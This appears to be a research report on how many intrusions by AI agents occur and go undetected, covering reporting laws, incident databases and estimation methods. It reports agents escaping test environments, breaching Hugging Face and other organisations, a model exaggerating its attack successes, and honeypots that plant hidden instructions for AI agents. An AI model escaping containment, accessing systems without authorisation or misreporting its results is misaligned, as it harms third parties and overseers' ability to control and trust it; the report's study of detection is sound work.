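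These statements are weaker evidence against a breach than they seem. An institution that has "not identified" a breach may be telling the truth and still have had one. An outsider who recorded this as a cover-up would be mistaking a failure to detect the breach for a failure to disclose it. Public bodies also have an obvious reason to deny losing voters' and taxpayers' data.

Gambit also stood to gain from the story, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Claude had exaggerated its successes in the espionage campaign, so a conversation in which it claims to have breached an agency does not prove that it did. Dragos' analysis provides strong evidence in the case of the water utility, but the evidence is less clear for the agencies that denied a breach.

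Mexico's anticorruption ministry has opened inquiries, according to *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026). In March 2026, one of the main questions was still whether the data had come from outside access or from insiders misusing their credentials. The OECD's monitor listed the case as an incident without an answer to that question. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data*, acknowledges the denials and gives AI-generated reasoning for the listing.

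The count depends heavily on which evidence is accepted. The researchers' account would give nine victim organisations, but counting only those that have confirmed the intrusion might give none.

### What the law requires developers to report

Reporting laws could reduce the number of known intrusions that stay private. But AI-specific reporting laws apply mainly to the largest developers, and they define incidents in ways that exclude many intrusions.

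| Law | Who must report, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
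| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, to the state | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office | A "serious incident", such as serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |

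A similar Illinois law for large frontier developers takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will also require annual independent audits.

The definition in California's SB 53 would exclude most of the stray-agent intrusions of 2026. Nobody died or was injured, and the law limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A lawyer might argue that some of the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment did this, but that argument would be much harder to make about a model that Irregular had accidentally connected to the internet.

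The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an agent that reads Europeans' personal data could qualify. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several of the stray agents were running in tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but regulators and courts would have to decide whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

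Developers' reports need not become public, but from 2027 California's emergency office will publish a yearly summary that omits the details of individual cases. These summaries could eventually provide a useful count, though outsiders will not be able to match it to cases in an incident database.

### A deadline that starts with awareness

All the deadlines depend on someone knowing about the incident. Anthropic took about six months or more to find its January 2026 intrusion. Even if that intrusion had met California's definition, the 15-day period would have started only when Anthropic found it. A developer that never searched its transcripts would not miss the deadline, because the 15-day period would never start.

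Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and then had three incidents to explain to the public, while a competitor that did not look had nothing to report. This gives companies a reason not to search, and stricter reporting rules alone could strengthen it. Lowenstein Sandler makes a related point about records that companies keep but do not review, calling logs that no one queries "archaeology."

A duty to search would deal with this more directly. The AI Act partly imposes one by requiring providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents as well as report them. An independent auditor who thought to check might also find that a developer is not reviewing its agents' activity. Neither measure would help with attackers who run downloaded models.

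The victim may also have a duty to report. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation must tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law does not require the organisation to establish whether the intruder was an AI agent, so a company can comply fully without the breach being counted as an AI intrusion.

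### Must a developer tell the victim?

Neither California's law nor the AI Act gives developers a general duty to tell an organisation that their agent has broken into its systems. Data-breach laws mostly place their duties on the organisation that held the data. So when only the developer knows that a stray agent has broken in, it may have no specific duty to tell the victim, and the victim cannot carry out its own duties.

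Contracts can fill part of the gap. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies check whether their agreements with AI providers and testing firms require notice of an incident that starts in the supplier's systems and reaches theirs. Such a clause may help a customer, but it doesn't help a company whose only connection to the test was a web address that matched a made-up name.

In practice, developers have decided for themselves when and whom to notify. Anthropic sent its notices in July 2026 within three days of identifying the incidents, while OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the access to the Medicare portal. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so it is unclear how many of the roughly 30 targets it notified.

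OpenAI waited because it wanted to give a detailed account. That reason has some merit, since a vague or mistaken warning can waste a victim's time. But a developer could send a short warning first and the details later. EU cybersecurity rules already require operators of important services to report significant incidents to the authorities this way, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The victim can also lose evidence during a month's delay. Services Australia heard about the access after 84 days. An organisation that kept its logs for the standard 90 days would by then have had six days left to save them.

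## What do AI incident databases count?

Even after an AI intrusion becomes public, it isn't counted until it is added to a database. The databases work so differently that the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's July disclosure together have four entries in one and at least twelve in another.

### How the main collections work

Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. The AIID's *About* page names only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. By July 2026 Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so the size of the collection depends heavily on how much one person has time to read.

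The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Unauthorised access can count as harm, so an intrusion could qualify even if the agent only looked around and left. A failed attempt could also qualify if it came close enough to causing harm. Incident numbers had reached at least 1846 by late November 2026, according to the database's *AI agent system developers* page, but this is not an exact total because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

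The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software in place of editors. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. A news service goes through more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Another model writes a summary and compares it with existing entries to check whether the event is new.

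The OECD does not independently verify AIM's results and thinks AIM probably contains only a subset of the world's AI incidents. In mid-November 2026, AIM listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AIID. Hazards and duplicates account for part of the difference.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, and people spot-check the results. It adds no cases of its own, so it cannot reveal incidents that the AIID missed, but it is a good guide to what the AIID contains. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is generating deepfake videos of real people. Most of the incidents with malicious actors are frauds, scams or other targeted manipulation. Only 2% of incidents happened before the AI system was deployed, whereas most of the known stray agents were running in developers'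 tests. The AIID's total therefore doesn't indicate how many intrusions have happened.

Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to covering stray agents. Paolo Passeri, who compiles statistics on cyberattacks, published this live list in October 2026. It includes reported incidents in which an agent escaped its test environment, exceeded its instructions or acted without authorisation. Some of these are probably not intrusions, since an agent can exceed its instructions without leaving its user's computer. The total updates every time the page loads. Adding up the figures in the chart of AI companies would overstate the total, because an event that involves two companies counts once for each. In his notes, Passeri explains this but does not discuss what the list may have missed.

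### Inside AI Hacking Incidents

*AI Hacking Incidents* deals with attacks by people who use AI. The security writer Daniel Miessler built it from reports by AI providers, security firms, governments and the press. Each entry is one operation in which a source states that the attackers used AI, or gives good reason to suspect it. Miessler invites corrections in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), which admits that the list has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong". On 17 November 2026 it contained the following:

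| | Entries | Share of all 289 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Year** | | |
| 2023 | 5 | 2% |
| 2024 | 27 | 9% |
| 2025 | 80 | 28% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 61% |
| **Evidence that the attackers used AI** | | |
| Confirmed | 146 | 51% |
| Strong | 110 | 38% |
| Suspected | 33 | 11% |
| **Role of the AI** | | |
| Ran the attack on its own | 25 | 9% |
| Ran it partly on its own | 67 | 23% |
| Assisted a person | 197 | 68% |
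| **Independent publishers** | | |
| Two or more | 57 | 20% |
| One | 201 | 70% |
| None; known only through another incident database | 31 | 11% |

A "confirmed" entry requires the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator to state that the attackers used AI and to have evidence such as recovered prompts. A "strong" entry depends on an inference, for example by a security firm that finds code an AI seems to have written. Neither grade means the attack succeeded. One confirmed entry is a failed attempt in 2024 to deceive the password company LastPass by imitating its chief executive's voice.

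Many of the entries are not intrusions. All five from 2023 and at least ten of the 27 from 2024 involve faked voices or faces. A criminal who imitates an executive on a video call to obtain a payment commits fraud but may not break into any computer system.

In 92 entries, 79 of them from 2026, the AI ran the attack at least partly on its own. These entries are a better starting point for counting AI-agent intrusions. But 92 could be an overcount, because an entry can describe a failed attack, or an undercount, because an entry can describe an operation with many victims. The list is also about attackers who used AI, so stray agents don't fit it well.

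Seventy percent of the entries have only one independent publisher, so a mistake in a single report could easily go uncorrected. Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many incidents all of them missed, but the usual method assumes that nobody copied one list from another, and the 31 entries from other databases break that assumption.

### One disclosure, three incidents or six runs

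Anthropic's July disclosure can produce very different totals. All the numbers below describe the same events.

| What is counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Public disclosures | 1 |
| Victim organisations, or incidents as Anthropic defines them | 3 |
| Test runs | 6 |
| Systems affected | At least 17 |
| Targets scanned in one of the runs | About 9,000 |

The 17 systems are the 15 that ran the malicious package and at least one at each of the other two companies.

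An insurer needs to know how many organisations became victims, while a developer may want to know how often its models carry out intrusions. The disclosure reports three victims, and six runs with intrusions among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The incident databases cannot provide such a rate because nobody knows how many runs AI agents have made worldwide.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) followed Anthropic's division and created three records. *Incident 1627* covers all four runs against the company whose web address matched a made-up one. *Incident 1629* (2026) covers the research model that scanned the 9,000 targets. Anthropic had not given exact dates, so all three records carry the disclosure date, 30 July. A fourth record, for the January intrusion that Anthropic's first search missed, has a September date.

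AIM has at least four entries on the same disclosure. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) appeared on the day of the disclosure and treats the three incidents as one. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) followed on 1 September. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines intrusions by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's models. The entry about congressional scrutiny mentioned earlier combines intrusions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

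The two databases differ even more on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database has a single record, *Incident 1604* (2026), with 12 reports attached. One report covers the Modal customer whose application the agents took over, but the record lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed parties.

AIM has at least nine entries that include the Hugging Face attack, dated from 21 July to 27 August. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) came first and is broadly accurate. Some of the later ones are not:

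- The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, nine days after it ended.
- The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reports breaches at Hugging Face and Modal, but also that no agents left OpenAI's network.
- The OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) presents the attack as a mishap during trials of a new feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

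AIM's four-day window for grouping articles explains why stories from August became new entries, but not why two entries are both dated 28 July. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four other platforms, while the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) mentions one customer. The model that compares summaries may have classified these as different attacks.

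If we count one intrusion per victim organisation per episode, as suggested earlier, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosure together account for six intrusions. The victims were the owner of the storage account, the Modal customer, Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. The AIID has four records of these intrusions, and AIM has at least twelve entries.

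### Hundreds of attacks in one entry

AIM can also count too few incidents. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry for an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. These were a subset of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The number of accounts doesn't equal the number of intrusions, since one attacker can use several accounts and many attacks fail. Still, if only a tenth of the accounts belonged to people who broke into something, and each of those people had two accounts, this entry would represent about 40 attackers.

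Other entries have the same problem. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) treats a security firm's annual report as an incident. *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China*, also from the OECD, combines data breaches, credit card theft and account hijacking in one entry. AIM can therefore overcount a famous hack ninefold while counting hundreds of obscure attacks as a single incident.

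The same question applies to criminal groups. The withdrawn MIT Sloan working paper counted 74 AI-driven attacks by the ransomware group Funksec. *AI Hacking Incidents* has one entry for Funksec's AI-assisted ransomware, dated December 2024. The single entry is easier to defend, but it doesn't show how many victims there were.

The editors of the AI Incident Database decide what to count as one incident based on what will be most useful to someone searching the database. Under Atherton and McGregor's guidelines, a coordinated campaign can be one incident, but editors usually prefer separate records if they have independent documentation for each victim or date. They can also record both a campaign and one of its attacks. The database has a single record for the 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic did not name the targets, so the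 editors had little material for separate records.

The AIID can also group repeated events as "variants" of the first one if they involve the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular AI system can cause the same harm thousands of times, far more often than editors could record. Grouping these events is a sensible way to save work, but if the same Claude model broke into 50 more companies in the same way, the database's incident count might hardly change.

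### Which intrusions get in?

Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. They expect it to under-represent harm inside private organisations, where most intrusions happen.

The number of reports attached to each AIID record roughly fits this expectation. Each of Anthropic's three July incidents has 16 reports, although the most serious exposed only a few hundred rows of data. A suspected Chinese operation that reportedly used AI agents to steal personnel records from Taiwan's government has four, and an attack on South Korean financial institutions has one. But the counts also depend on which articles the editors choose to attach. A reported $6.34 billion breach of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance has only four reports, though it very likely attracted at least as much attention as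 Anthropic's tests.

Some records have only one report. If that article had not appeared, or nobody had submitted it, the attack would be missing from the database. Many similar attacks are probably missing for these reasons. AIM may have less of a problem with language because its news service covers the whole world, but a journalist still has to write the story.

Intrusions are more likely to make the news when they do visible harm. Ransomware can close a hospital or a factory, whereas a company can carry on as before after someone quietly copies its data. AIM's software does not assess an intrusion that no article mentions, and this is a bigger obstacle to counting quiet intrusions than AIM's definition of harm or its standard of evidence. The software classed the unauthorised access by Anthropic's models as harm to property. In another case, it classed a claim about job losses as an incident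 while noting that the information was "unverified and anonymous".

Developers that publish their findings also appear more often. Anthropic has four AIID records for stray agents because it searched its transcripts and published the results. Someone comparing Anthropic with a developer that never searched could easily conclude that the other developer's models were safer. *AI Hacking Incidents* has a similar bias. An AI provider's own records are among the best evidence for a "confirmed" entry, and no provider has records of attacks that use downloaded models. The list names the model in only 119 of its 289 entries.

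No one seems to have published a measurement of how many real AI intrusions any of these databases contains. Mengesha and colleagues measured over-counting when they checked AIM, but not how many cases were missing.

### Databases for learning from cases

According to Paeth and colleagues, the AIID's goal is to make similar incidents less likely to happen again. Its maintainers can fairly answer complaints about its coverage by saying that they did not build it to measure rates. They took inspiration from a public catalogue of software flaws that gives each flaw a standard identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The About page compares the database to records of transport accidents, which help to prevent new ones.

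For this purpose, a few good descriptions can be enough. A developer who reads how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package can check whether its own test environment is really offline. That check is useful whether there have been three such incidents or 300. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers not to treat the AIID as a complete census, or to compare companies' safety by their incident counts without knowing how much each company's systems are used.

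This defence works less well for the other collections. Miessler built *AI Hacking Incidents* to find out "how much attackers are really using AI", which is a question about quantity. The site clearly warns that it counts published reports, but readers who want an answer to that question will probably use the totals anyway. The OECD hopes that AIM will help to show patterns of risk, and AIM's listing charts incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, is more careful. It divides the reports into 14 themes and analyses each theme's share of media coverage, which AIM's data can show.

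Gaps in coverage can also distort what people learn from individual cases. The best-documented stray agents come from developers' own tests, so most of the lessons are about sealing test environments. If ordinary companies' agents are breaking into other people's systems for different reasons, a developer could study every record in the AIID and still prepare for the wrong problem.

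## Can the number of undetected intrusions be estimated?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many AI intrusions go undetected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that none of its counts is an estimate of how common such failures are. In a report for IAPS on detecting attacks by AI agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers "currently lack an empirical basis for assessing this threat landscape".

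There are four ways to try to estimate the number of undetected intrusions: asking victims about intrusions that someone else found, comparing overlapping lists, planting cases, and multiplying the probabilities of each step from event to record. The results below are this report's own calculations, some based on published counts and others on invented numbers, which are labelled.

### Intrusions found without the victim's help

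Suppose a developer finds n intrusions in its own transcripts and then learns that k of the victims had already noticed. The estimate is

share of intrusions that victims notice = k / n

If a search found 50 intrusions and victims had noticed ten of them (invented numbers), the share noticed would be 20%. Each noticed intrusion would then represent five in total.

The real sample is much smaller. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July 2026 had noticed, so k / n is zero and the multiplier would require dividing by zero. It is still possible to calculate how high the true share could plausibly be. If victims notice a share v of intrusions, the chance that two victims both fail to notice is (1 − v)². Setting this to 5% gives

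v = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78

The 95% upper limit on the share of intrusions that victims notice is therefore 78%, which rules out very little. If victims noticed three quarters of all intrusions, they would still miss two in a row one time in 16.

An average estimate needs a starting assumption, which statisticians call a prior. A uniform prior treats every value of v between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the data arrive. After two misses, the probability density becomes 3(1 − v)², with an average of 25%. The average multiplier is

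∫ 3(1 − v)² / v dv, taken from 0 to 1

and this is infinite. Values of v close to zero have little probability, but they imply enormous multipliers, and two misses cannot rule them out. If an analyst decided in advance that v could not be below 1%, the average multiplier would be 9.7. With a cut-off of 0.1%, it would be 16. There is no evidence for either cut-off, so the average mostly reflects the analyst's choice. The median multiplier is more useful here. It is about 4.8 and hardly changes with the cut-off.

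More cases would help only if they would have entered the sample whether or not the victim noticed the intrusion. The Services Australia case meets this condition because OpenAI found the access to the Medicare portal in its own records. The Hugging Face case does not, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it.

The basis for including Hugging Face in the earlier figure of one in four is weak. The formula needs a sample chosen without regard to what victims noticed, and Hugging Face is the one victim that noticed. It was included on the assumption that OpenAI's own alert of 19 July would have led to the break-in anyway, but OpenAI's staff already knew about the break-in by then, which may have made them look harder.

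The choice makes a large difference:

| Sample | Victims who had noticed | 95% upper limit | Average estimate | Average multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two that Anthropic reached | 0 of 2 | 78% | 25% | Infinite |
| With Services Australia, which apparently had not noticed | 0 of 3 | 63% | 20% | Infinite |
| With Hugging Face as well, despite the problem | 1 of 4 | 75% | 33% | 5 |

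### Later cases that could enlarge the sample

Six more intrusions happened during Irregular's tests. Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026) covers five of them: three by Google's Gemini in May, one by a Meta model and one by an OpenAI model. Irregular told OpenAI about the OpenAI case on 29 July. The sixth is Anthropic's case from January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic discovered it in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

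It is unclear whether any of these six victims had noticed. If none had, the sample would be 0 of 9 noticed, with an upper limit of 28% and an average estimate of 9%. If all six had, it would be 6 of 9 noticed, with an average estimate of 64%. The developers know who the victims are and could ask them.

OpenAI could provide a much larger sample. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). If 100 of these organisations had suffered intrusions and 20 said they had already noticed, the 95% range for v would be about 13% to 29%, which would be far more informative than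 anything available now. Some of the activity was probably too minor to be an intrusion, so OpenAI would have to separate those cases first.

The question to victims would also need careful wording. According to Willison, agents started posting lists of links on a dormant German wiki on 24 May, and a moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. The moderator noticed the activity but had no obvious reason to suspect AI agents, so someone asking "Had you noticed?" could record either a yes or a no. By contrast, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found agent activity on its sites when it went looking for it after the news about OpenAI.

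The weakest assumption is that intrusions found this way resemble the ones that nobody has found. Apart from the Medicare case, all the intrusions in the enlarged sample come from one firm's tests. Several of the victims had weak passwords or exposed credentials, and such organisations may also be worse than average at noticing intruders. The sample is even less useful for attacks that people direct, because some of these, such as ransomware, involve telling the victim about the attack.

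Multiplying the number of intrusions per test run by the number of runs worldwide would avoid the need to ask victims, but it requires a general rate. BTW Media argues that Anthropic's 141,006 runs cannot provide one, because they differed in model, configuration and opportunity to reach the internet. Anthropic's figures support this. Its first review found three incidents, or one in every 47,000 runs. Its later review covered 481 million transcripts and brought the total to four, or one in every 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,600, although three of the incidents are the same. Most of the extra transcripts probably came from work where the model had no reason to attack anything.

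### Overlapping lists

Capture-recapture is a method that biologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If 20% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 20% of all the fish. With two lists of intrusions instead of two batches of fish, the Lincoln-Petersen formula is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

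where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of intrusions on both.

Suppose the police know of 60 AI intrusions and insurers know of 40, with 12 on both lists (invented numbers). The insurers know of 12 of the 60 police cases, or 20%. If they also know of 20% of all intrusions, their 40 cases are 20% of a total of 200. The two lists contain 88 different intrusions, so 112 would be on neither.

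This method works only if being on one list does not affect an intrusion's chance of being on the other. Anthropic's two reviews did not meet this condition, because Anthropic already knew about the three incidents from the first review when it did the second. The second review found four incidents, including those three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that Anthropic had found every incident, but the overlap was almost guaranteed and so provides no evidence of how many incidents both reviews missed.

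Lists that share sources overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Missed matches make it too high, and they are likely because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, databases can split one incident across several entries or group related events in one. If an analyst missed three of the 12 matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267.

Researchers have compiled several lists of websites that OpenAI's stray agents used. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI found 18 previously undisclosed sites, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported on 12 sites that the agents had reached. It is unclear how many sites the two lists share. An overlap of six would imply 36 sites in total, and an overlap of two would imply 108. The lists may not be independent, because the agents left links for each other that researchers could follow. Most of this activity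 was also closer to spam than to hacking, so an estimate of the number of sites would not be an estimate of the number of intrusions.

A better pair of lists would be OpenAI's notifications and the cases that Transluce found. OpenAI searches its own records, while Transluce searched public ones, so one might well be able to see an intrusion that the other missed. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, raises the possibility that OpenAI does not know how extensive the activity is. Comparing the lists could help to estimate its extent. With invented numbers, if OpenAI's list had 100 cases, including six of the eight that Transluce had found, the estimated total would be 133.

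The comparison would have to use OpenAI's list from before Transluce published its findings on 23 September. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 covers notifications up to 26 September, so it may include organisations that OpenAI learned about from Transluce. The attempted hacks that Transluce found would also have to be compared with attempts, not intrusions. Transluce would still miss agents that connected directly to their targets.

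### What 201 single reports imply

Capture-recapture can also use one list if it records how many sources reported each case. In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound for the number of cases that no source reported:

unreported cases ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of cases with exactly one source and f₂ the number with exactly two. If most cases have one source and few have two, the sources are probably missing many cases altogether.

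The bound allows some cases to attract much more attention than others. Suppose each case has its own average number of reports, λ, and the actual number varies around it at random (a Poisson distribution). The chances of no report, one report and two reports are then exp(−λ), λ × exp(−λ) and λ² × exp(−λ) / 2. Writing E for the average over all N cases, the expected numbers are

f₀ = N × E[exp(−λ)]

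f₁ = N × E[λ × exp(−λ)]

f₂ = N × E[λ² × exp(−λ)] / 2

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, implies that f₁² is at most 2f₀f₂. Dividing by 2f₂ shows that f₀, the number of unreported cases, is at least f₁²/(2f₂).

In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 cases have one independent publisher and 57 have two or more. Treating each publisher as a sighting gives

201² / (2 × 57) = 354

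The 57 include cases with three or more publishers, so f₂, the number with exactly two, may be smaller and the bound higher. If f₂ were 40, the bound would be 505. The 354 include the list's 31 cases without an independent publisher, so at least 323 are missing from the list.

Publishers often write about a case because someone else already has, so 354 is not a reliable count of hidden intrusions. Dragos, for example, analysed the attack on the Mexican water utility using material that Gambit had recovered. Suppose that in 29 of the 57 cases, every later report existed only because of the first, and that the other 28 had exactly two independent publishers. Those 29 would then count as single sightings, which would raise f₁ to 230, lower f₂ to 28 and increase the estimate to 945.

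Other cases could only have had one publisher. When an AI provider bans an attacker and describes what it saw in its own records, other firms may have no evidence to write about. If this applied to 100 of the 201 single reports, those reports would not be evidence of how often publishers miss cases, and removing them would reduce the result to 89. Plausible assumptions about how publishers work can therefore change the result about tenfold.

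The larger problem is that an intrusion nobody noticed has no chance of appearing on any list. A million more such intrusions would change neither the 201 nor the 57, so the result would still be 354. Chao's bound would still be true, because it is only a minimum, but it would be useless as an estimate of the total. At best, the 354 are attacks that someone knew about and could have published. Many would also be frauds or failed attempts, like many of the entries already on the list.

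The same method might work better inside one company, where several incomplete logs each record some of an agent's actions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it this way. The paper uses only synthetic data, so it can test the method but can't show how many actions real logs miss. An action that none of the logs could have recorded poses the same problem as an intrusion that nobody could have noticed.

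### Planted intrusions

Researchers can avoid the problem of the unknown total by creating the intrusions themselves. If authorised testers carry out M intrusions and the defenders notice x of them, then

estimated real intrusions = real intrusions noticed × M / x

Suppose testers break into a group of companies 20 times and the companies notice eight of the intrusions, or 40%. If the same companies noticed six real AI-agent intrusions that year, the estimated total is 15. Even a fairly large test like this would leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% range for the detection rate is 19% to 64%, so the total could be anything from nine to 31.

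The simulated attacks described earlier cannot provide values for x and M, because the researchers had no working security team whose responses they could count. A proper test would have to surprise the defenders and include organisations without a security team. It should also use AI agents, because human testers may be easier or harder to notice than agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect existing methods to be significantly worse at detecting attacks by agents than conventional attacks, partly because agents can keep changing their behaviour. This concern is reasonable for future agents, though the agents in the Hugging Face attack were quite noisy.

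The weakest assumption is that the planted intrusions resemble the real ones. Testers need permission, and an organisation that agrees to a test probably takes security more seriously than one that doesn't. Testers may also choose techniques that the defenders already know how to look for. Both would make the detection rate too high and the estimate of real intrusions too low. A test also measures only whether the victim notices an intrusion, not how many noticed intrusions reach an incident database, because nobody would publish a planted one as a real attack.

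### Decoys for AI agents

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records everyone who tries to break in. It has no legitimate users, so no ordinary activity can be mistaken for an attack. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, built one to find out how many attackers are AI agents.

Palisade Research's decoy accepts remote sign-ins and contains hidden instructions for language models. Its *LLM Honeypot Explainer* describes how an AI agent may follow these instructions, whereas an ordinary script cannot understand them. Palisade calls a visitor that responds to them a potential AI agent. It then checks the timing of the visitor's replies, which should help rule out people who responded out of curiosity. Palisade calls a visitor that passes both tests a confirmed agent.

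*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), the first paper from Palisade Research's honeypot project, reports 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents in about three months. By December 2025, the project's dashboard of the same name showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one confirmed agent per 5.5 million attempts. The 14 potential agents came from only seven internet addresses, and six of them came from two neighbouring addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

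The decoy can miss agents. If it recognises a share s of the agents that visit, then

agents that visited = confirmed agents / s

If s were 10% (a guess), the three confirmed agents would imply 30 agent visits among 16.6 million attempts. For agents to account for even 1% of the attempts, the decoy would have had to detect only about one in 55,000 agent visits. This is good evidence that agents made up only a tiny share of mass sign-in attempts up to the end of 2025.

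However, a share of attempts differs greatly from a share of attackers or of successful intrusions. Simple scripts try thousands of passwords, and one address made 156,368 of the attempts, while an agent that finds a working password on its first try counts as one attempt. A decoy also attracts only attackers who try whatever machines they come across. The spies who used Claude against about 30 chosen organisations would have had no reason to visit it.

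The weakest assumption is that agents will read the hidden instructions and obey them. AI developers train their models to ignore such instructions, so newer agents may be less likely to obey them, and s could fall from year to year. The count could then stay flat even if the number of agents rose rapidly. The figures also end before 2026, when most of the at least partly automated attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* took place.

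Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on agents. A network of varied decoys would be more useful than a single one, especially if some imitated the databases and web applications that stray agents entered in 2026. Its operators could measure s by sending their own agents to the decoys and counting how many they recognised. Even then, they would learn how often agents attack such machines, but not how often real owners notice.

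### Multiplying the steps for directed attacks

The remaining method is to reverse the earlier formula for the expected count. If a database contains C entries, F of which do not belong, then

N = (C − F) / (d × a × p × r)

The table below labels the four shares and gives scenarios for intrusions by AI agents under human direction. Only one of the inputs comes from a measurement.

| Step | Low undercount | Middle | High undercount | Basis |
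| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices (d) | 60% | 35% | 10% | Guesses |
| Someone traces it to AI (a) | 50% | 20% | 5% | Guesses |
| Someone makes it public (p) | 50% | 20% | 10% | Middle: share of Hive's ransomware victims who told the police. Others: guesses |
| The database records it (r) | 80% | 50% | 25% | Guesses |
| **Recording share** | 12% | 0.7% | 0.0125% | Calculated |
| **Undercount multiplier** | 8 | 143 | 8,000 | Calculated |

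Even the Hive figure is only a stand-in, since telling the police about an attack is different from making it public. The middle scenario is the product of four numbers that each seem reasonable, and is not strictly a best estimate.

*AI Hacking Incidents* includes 92 attacks that AI ran at least partly by itself. Suppose, as another guess, that 40 of them were AI-agent intrusions with one victim each. The estimated total would then be about 330 in the low scenario, 5,700 in the middle one and 320,000 in the high one. Quoting only the middle figure would be misleading because the range is so wide.

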